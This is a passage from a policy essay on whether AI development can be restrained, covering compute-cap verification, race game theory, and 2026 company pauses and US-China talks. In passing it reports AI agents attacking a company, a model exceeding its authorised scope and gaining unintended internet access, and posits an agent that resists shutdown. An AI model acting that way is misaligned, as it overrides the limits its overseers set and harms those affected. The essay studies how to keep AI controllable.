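He suggests that governments might eventually replace the cap with limits on specific capabilities, which would not need relaxing if they matched the danger closely. His examples include a system's ability to copy itself without help and its ability to do a large fraction of today's cognitive work. Banning self-copying might cost little, but banning systems that can do most office work would give up much of what investors are hoping for.

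### What inspectors can see

Daley draws on a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that explains why states manage to control some dual-use technologies and not others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to look more closely. *Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When integration is high, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

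Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies. The table gives examples of the four combinations.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: the fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

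A treaty banning military AI would belong in the bottom right corner. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the two uses apart would learn a great deal about both. On this point the theory supports Dasdan's pessimism.

A cap on training computation is easier to check, because the inspector only has to recognise a large training run, whatever its purpose. It needs thousands of specialised chips, plenty of electricity and a cooling system. That makes a cap look more like the agreements on warships and aircraft that have worked. Daley places the computing clusters used for frontier AI between missiles, which are easy to see, and biotechnology, which is hard to separate from ordinary industry.

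The clusters still do many other jobs, including commercial and intelligence work. An inspector who studied their records could learn how a company runs its experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Daley wants monitoring that reveals almost nothing beyond whether a cluster complies. He describes cryptographic methods that might let a chip report how people have used it without disclosing the details, but he considers their reliability against a hostile government unproven.

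Even good monitoring leaves some doubt, and politicians have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

The other two approaches depend on how software behaves, which satellites can't observe. Auditors would need access to the system itself, one of a developer's most valuable secrets. The cap is therefore the easiest rule to check, but it is also the crudest measure of danger, and the rule closest to what people fear requires the most trust. The cap may also become harder to check if better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems on smaller, less visible clusters.

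### Military and civilian AI

Dasdan's claim that stopping military AI means stopping economic AI is a strong objection to a ban based on use. A partial renunciation would instead ban systems that people cannot control. An army could keep a targeting program that its officers can correct and switch off, but a company could not keep a customer-service agent that resisted being shut down. The army would have its own reasons to accept this rule, because a weapon it cannot control endangers it.

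However, controllable and uncontrollable systems may come from the same chips, data and research, and a small change could turn one into the other. Scher and colleagues propose research restrictions partly for this reason. So dual use doesn't rule out a partial renunciation, but it means a strict one would also restrict some work on AI that people could have controlled.

### Stopping on a continuous scale

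Kahn and Horowitz argue in their AI Frontiers commentary that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, which makes any limit, such as 10²⁴ operations, look arbitrary.

Arms control treaties often use arbitrary numbers. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although a test of 151 kilotons would hardly have been different. The limits on warships in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty forced its members to scrap dozens of them. An imprecise limit can still be useful if it leaves a margin of safety.

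Gradual change helps the case for a limit in one respect, because if the value of AI rises smoothly, setting the limit slightly too low loses little, while setting it slightly too high could be disastrous. But it also makes the limit hard to defend later. A company can always ask for a small increase that would bring some benefit and add hardly any risk, and a series of such increases could take developers far past the original limit. A limit on computation also becomes less strict as algorithms improve, whereas the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests kept its meaning from year to year.

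### Why customers want autonomy

A more difficult objection is that customers pay for the features that make control hard. Aguirre says that AI companies expect employers to pay thousands of dollars a year for a system that replaces a worker, but not for a tool that makes workers more productive. Replacing a worker takes autonomy and usually some generality, so a rule that removes both would also remove the most profitable product.

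The usual reply is that a system can be both autonomous and controllable. A manager can let an employee send emails without approval and still set a budget, withhold the keys to the safe and dismiss the employee. Engineers could give AI agents similar limits. Aguirre suggests combining several simpler components whose work people can follow, so that only the combined system is both general and highly capable. Developers could also use part of a computing budget for a general model and the rest to make it excellent at one job.

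Customers have their own reasons to want human oversight while agents remain unreliable. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step task correctly only about half the time, so it is worth paying someone to check its work. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time, and the checker mostly slows it down. Customers may therefore want less oversight as systems improve, even though people most need to be able to stop the most capable systems. Employers might still pay for an emergency off switch, but a government would probably have to require any safeguard that slowed work down much.

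### How much of the benefit would survive?

Suppose that a full ban on more capable AI would lose a benefit *L*, and that the systems allowed under a partial renunciation would still provide a share *s* of it. The cost of the partial renunciation is then

**(1 − *s*) × *L*.**

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which better AI makes output 7% higher. The last column shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking to get the rest of the gain from unrestricted AI, when the alternative is to rely permanently on the permitted systems. It uses the break-even formula with logarithmic utility and a *v* of 5, but assumes that unrestricted AI would double consumption.

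| Share kept, *s* | Cost of a five-year restriction | Cost of a permanent one | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full ban) | $39 trillion | $280 trillion | 12% |
| 0.5 | $20 trillion | $140 trillion | 5% |
| 0.9 | $4 trillion | $28 trillion | 0.9% |

If *s* is 0.9, a permanent partial renunciation costs less than a five-year full ban. The acceptable risk also falls steeply, because people who already have most of the gain have much less reason to gamble for the rest. Someone who would accept a 10% risk to double consumption when the alternative is no gain should refuse that risk when safer systems can supply half the gain.

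The answer then depends on *s*, and existing evidence is consistent with almost any value. In Sytsma's simulations, AI tools added only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth and autonomous agents added 4, which would make *s* about 0.05. But Sytsma assumes that people can control the agents, so in his model banning all autonomous agents would eliminate nearly all the growth from AI, while banning only uncontrollable ones would eliminate none of it.

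Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by staying with controllable AI. He points out that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind the language model GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of incredible growth. These examples show that controllable AI can be very valuable, but not how much more valuable other systems would be, which is what *s* measures. Aguirre accepts that some medical advances would take longer and calls this a real cost.

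Keep the Future Human also promises in its conclusion that the limits leave room for an "enormous" AI industry. That could be true even with a low *s*, if the industry would have been many times larger without the limits.

Companies could improve the evidence by reporting how much of their revenue comes from agents that work alone and how much from tools that assist people. Economists could give similar firms the same model with different amounts of human oversight and compare costs, errors and output. They could also test whether narrow systems do as well as general ones in fields such as drug discovery. Finding that tightly controlled agents perform almost as well as unrestricted ones would support a high *s*. But these studies would measure today's systems, and *s* could fall if later systems gained more from acting alone.

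Negotiators would need some estimate even without a precise figure. Finke suggests that one condition for relaxing a cap could be a class of provably safe systems that yields a "significant fraction" of the benefit of unrestricted AI, but he doesn't say how large that fraction should be. A government that hoped for rapid growth would probably want a larger fraction than one that mainly feared losing control.

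### When a company delays a model

A company might also hold back a model when no rule requires it to. For example, a developer might cancel a planned release because, in internal tests, the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (roughly, the actions it has permission to take).

That would be a postponement rather than a renunciation, because the developer would still have the model. It could correct the model's behaviour and sell it later, or use what it had learned to build a successor. It would lose some months of sales and perhaps some customers to competitors, but its existing products would keep earning money. A decision made after training also can't prevent an accident during testing. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would apply earlier.

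The developer would also have a commercial reason to wait. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its permissions on their computers, and a serious accident could cost the developer far more than a late release. Self-interest may therefore be enough to delay a product that customers might not trust, but it is a much weaker restraint on a model that serves its customers well while carrying a small risk of disaster for everyone else.

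## Can restraint hold when a rival would profit from breaking it?

The break-even risk calculated earlier applies to a single decision-maker. With several, an agreement they all want can still collapse, because each would do better by breaking it.

Suppose two companies, A and B, both sell controllable AI. Each can hold back, selling only controllable AI, or build an uncontrollable system. The table gives their profits in invented units, with A's first.

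| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 4, 15 |
| **A builds** | 15, 4 | 7, 7 |

If company B holds back, company A earns 15 by building and 10 by holding back. If B builds, A earns 7 by building and 4 by holding back. A should therefore build regardless of what it expects B to do, and the same reasoning applies to B. When both build, they earn 7 each instead of the 10 each they would earn by both holding back, because a race makes them duplicate research and cut prices. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, since a company that trusts its rival's promise still gains 5 by breaking its own.

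### Adding a shared catastrophe

Now suppose that building brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each company 100, whichever of them caused it. Suppose also that the companies use similar methods, so their two systems would fail together and the risk is still 10% if both build. Each company then expects to lose 10 from catastrophe whether one company builds or both do.

| | B holds back | B builds |
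|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | −6, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −6 | −3, −3 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, because if A expects B to hold back, A gets 10 by doing the same and only 5 by building. But the race is stable too. If B builds, A faces the catastrophe anyway, so A does better to build and earn some money first (−3) than to hold back (−6).

The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In this example, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 38% chance that B will. If the risk of catastrophe were 6%, A would need to be 75% sure that B would hold back, and below 5% even certainty would not be enough.

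A race is harder to sustain if each new system adds a danger of its own. If the two systems failed independently, the combined risk would be 19%, and A would do better to hold back alone and get −6 than to join B and get −12.

Restraint also requires both companies to believe the danger is serious. Suppose A puts the risk at 10% and B puts it at 1%. B expects 14 from building alone, so it will build regardless of what A does. If A knows this, it should build as well. A single sceptic can therefore draw companies that fear the outcome into a race. This is likely to happen because estimates of the risk differ widely.

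These figures assume a partial renunciation. If holding back meant giving up all new AI and earning 6 instead of 10, a lone builder would gain 9 rather than 5, and only a risk above 9% would deter it. Companies that ignored the risk wouldn't want an agreement, because they would earn 7 each by racing. Opportunity cost therefore makes an agreement less attractive as well as harder to keep.

### Dasdan's theorem

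Dasdan generalises the first table to any number of actors. His theorem has five conditions:

1. Several independent actors each make their own decision.
2. Each can hold back or seek an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better, whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if nobody did.
5. Nobody can enforce an agreement, for example because there is no higher authority or because cheating is hard to see.

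The theorem concerns situations that meet the first two conditions. According to Dasdan, if the other three conditions also hold, a race is the only stable outcome, is worse for everyone than mutual restraint, and persists until the structure changes; if any of the three fails, at least one of these results fails too.

The main step of the proof is that no outcome in which somebody holds back is stable, because by condition 3 that actor would gain by switching. That leaves only the outcome in which everybody races. Conditions 4 and 5 add that this outcome is bad for everyone and that nobody can fix it, which is close to restating the conclusion.

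The "only if" half of the theorem is too strong. In the example with one sceptic, condition 3 fails for A because A would hold back if B did. Yet the race is still the only stable outcome, and it is worse for both than mutual restraint. Dasdan's proof shows only that mutual restraint *can* be stable when condition 3 fails.

He argues on commercial and strategic grounds that AI meets condition 3. A company could capture the market by going faster while its rivals hold back, and would become obsolete if it held back while they went faster. He brings in catastrophe only under condition 4, where he has to explain why a company that expects to win the race shouldn't prefer to race. He replies that a catastrophe would also hit the winner, that a lead may not last, and that nobody knows in advance who will win. He supports the last point with the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came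 close to the leaders in early 2025 with far less computing power.

He even claims that the risk makes winning worth less than nothing. But a company that believed this would not want to build even if its rivals held back, so condition 3 would fail, and the danger itself can make restraint stable. Conditions 3 and 4 can both hold if the risk companies perceive is too small to deter a lone builder, or if they ignore the risk when deciding whether to build.

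Dasdan partly recognises the problem. His "critical caveat" is that condition 4 depends on actors counting catastrophic risk in their decisions, an assumption he considers more tenuous than the existence of the risk. If actors discount the risk, he still expects a race, but one that mainly wastes money on duplicated research and bidding wars for staff. His severity index then falls from about 3,981 to about 1,000, close to his figures for climate change and bank runs.

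He includes bank runs among the cases that meet all five conditions, but they fit the second table better. In the standard economic model, a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank should do the same. Deposit insurance prevents most runs by removing the reason to fear what other depositors will do. A similar assurance about rivals might be enough to restrain AI companies, if they believe uncontrollable AI is dangerous.

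### What the companies have done

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the right-hand column in both tables, where a company that holds back while its rival builds loses money without making anyone much safer.

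In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

Companies did pause some work in the following months. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published the same month, Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, when a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. It resumed on October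 1 after tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the next delay on November 30, though no accident had preceded it. The company had moved the main training run for its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January.

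These pauses moved expensive staff to different work and will delay the successors to existing models. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* describes its September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost", though it gives no figure. Finke credits American developers with a seven-month lead over Chinese ones, and six weeks is about a fifth of that. But both companies kept selling their existing products, and neither gave up a system permanently. No pause so far has come close to Dasdan's own test of his theory, which was a verified pause of at least twelve months among the major developers.

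Self-interest could explain much of this, as it could a delayed release. A reputation for caution, for example, helps with recruitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei advising new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that its example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

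The most telling evidence may be the difference between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants the law to require. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Amodei suggested Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would therefore accept a delay at least four times as long if its American competitors had to wait as well.

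### What they have said

AI developers have gone much further in their statements about restraint than in their conduct. On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of progress. Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who endorsed it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

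Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to a renunciation on November 30. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and they called on every leading developer to make the same commitment. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and developers could raise those limits as safety methods improve. They suggested measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Before going past the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor the model.

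That commitment costs OpenAI nothing until it could profitably build a system that it couldn't control. The company would also be judging its own safeguards. It did make a small sacrifice by publishing its perplexity results, which competitors might find useful. Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In terms of the second table, they claim to be willing to hold back but can't tell whether their rivals are.

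Investors may make longer pauses harder. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, so it now has public shareholders who expect growth. According to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, a decision that is also a postponement.

### What governments have agreed

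President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it needed care. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he added, using his abbreviation of "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). He also made the economic argument, crediting the technology with extraordinary prosperity and growth.

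Even so, his government has begun talking to China. In September the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ mainly in what they call the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

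According to Bessent, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed when they met in Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's official news agency reported more broadly that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI stays under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

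Neither account includes a limit on what companies may train, which is the profitable activity. The military rule the two governments agreed on is easy to keep, because generals already want to decide when their own forces attack. Bessent said that competition would not affect it, and in the same interview he called for American companies to keep their technological lead.

### Can restraint be made to pay?

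A government can change the payoffs for companies under its authority. In the first table, a penalty of 6 for building would reduce a lone builder's profit from 15 to 9, and each company's profit when both build from 7 to 1. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. The penalty can be smaller if companies already believe that building is risky. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 3%, a penalty of just over 2 would make mutual restraint stable.

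Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits, and to let regulators block dangerous training runs or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that dominant companies would use the rules against smaller ones. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models can't. Exempting small models would partly answer this objection, but safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that users can download and alter. According to Ya Libnan, there were no new laws and no real enforcement by early December.

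An American law would also fail to cover Chinese companies. Congress would have to decide whether to restrict American companies when China might not restrict its own, so the United States would be in the same position as company A.

For countries further behind, access to chips could be a reward for holding back. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how the American government came close to such a system in January 2025. Trusted allies would get advanced chips easily, countries of concern would get none, and the rest would receive quotas. The paper objects that the system sorted countries by their alliances and place in the supply chain instead of by evidence of danger. To reward restraint, a system would have to give better terms to any country that verifiably declined to build uncontrollable AI.

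A government that gave up its own AI programme in return for American chips would also have to trust that the supply would survive the next change in US policy. Within four months, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers under a revenue-sharing arrangement. In November 2026 it tightened China's access again, including access to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

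Other proposals would share finished AI services or the income from them. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of chips to prevent dangerous development elsewhere. A country that could cheaply use the best controllable systems would have much less reason to spend billions building its own.

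The Montreal Protocol's fund is a precedent for paying poorer countries to give up a technology, but paying them to give up AI could require far more money. At their latest reported sales rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in as much in about 11 days as the fund has received in more than 30 years.

China is making its own offers. Xi has promised to help developing countries build their AI capabilities, and has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. As reported, these offers don't require anyone to give anything up. They could reduce demand for new national AI programmes, but they also weaken any American threat to withhold AI, since a country that lost access to American AI could turn to China.

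A penalty gives a country a reason to change its behaviour only if the change would end the penalty. American chip controls make AI development more expensive for China, but they give it no reason to renounce uncontrollable systems, because it would face the controls either way. Gupta and Reddie also point out that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the controls. Even an offer to lift the controls might not achieve much now. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, because China is trying to develop its own chips.

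### The United States and China

The United States could penalize South Korea and Taiwan for pursuing nuclear weapons because both depended on American credit, trade and protection. No country has that kind of power over the United States or China. The Netherlands and Taiwan may come closest, since a Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-making machines and a Taiwanese one manufactures most of the best AI chips. Together they could badly damage American AI companies. But Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and the Netherlands is an American ally, so neither is likely to try.

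The remaining option is reciprocity, where each side holds back only as long as the other does. Suppose the first table shows yearly profits for the United States and China. If one side cheats, it earns 15 a year until the other finds out, and then both race and earn 7 a year. If each side values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, cheating is more profitable than restraint only when it stays hidden for at least five years. At 70%, two years would be enough. A government that worries mostly about the next election, or that expects the agreement to collapse anyway, is closer to 70%.

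Inspectors would therefore have to discover a serious violation before the cheater benefited from it, but they wouldn't have to discover every violation immediately. The deadline could be much earlier than the example suggests, because the calculation assumes that the other side can still respond. If a hidden project could produce an overwhelming advantage within a year, the cheater would have little to fear from a rival that resumed racing afterwards.

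If Finke is right that the United States has a seven-month lead, it could make the first move by waiting 90 days and still keep more than half of that lead, even if Chinese developers continued at full speed. Washington could extend the wait only if Beijing matched it. But Bessent treats the lead as America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so this government would probably see even a short wait as a serious loss.

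China would have a different objection, because an agreement to stop at current levels would preserve the American lead, as the Baruch Plan seemed to do in nuclear weapons. A common limit that Chinese developers could still reach would be fairer to China, but American companies would lose their lead. Selling China better chips could compensate it for holding back, but those chips would also help it race if the agreement failed.

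The dialogue's plans for sharing test methods and reporting incidents include no penalties, but they could give both governments the same evidence about the danger. If American and Chinese testers independently found that developers could not reliably shut down their most capable systems, each government would have a selfish reason to hold back. Each would still need some assurance that the other had drawn the same conclusion.
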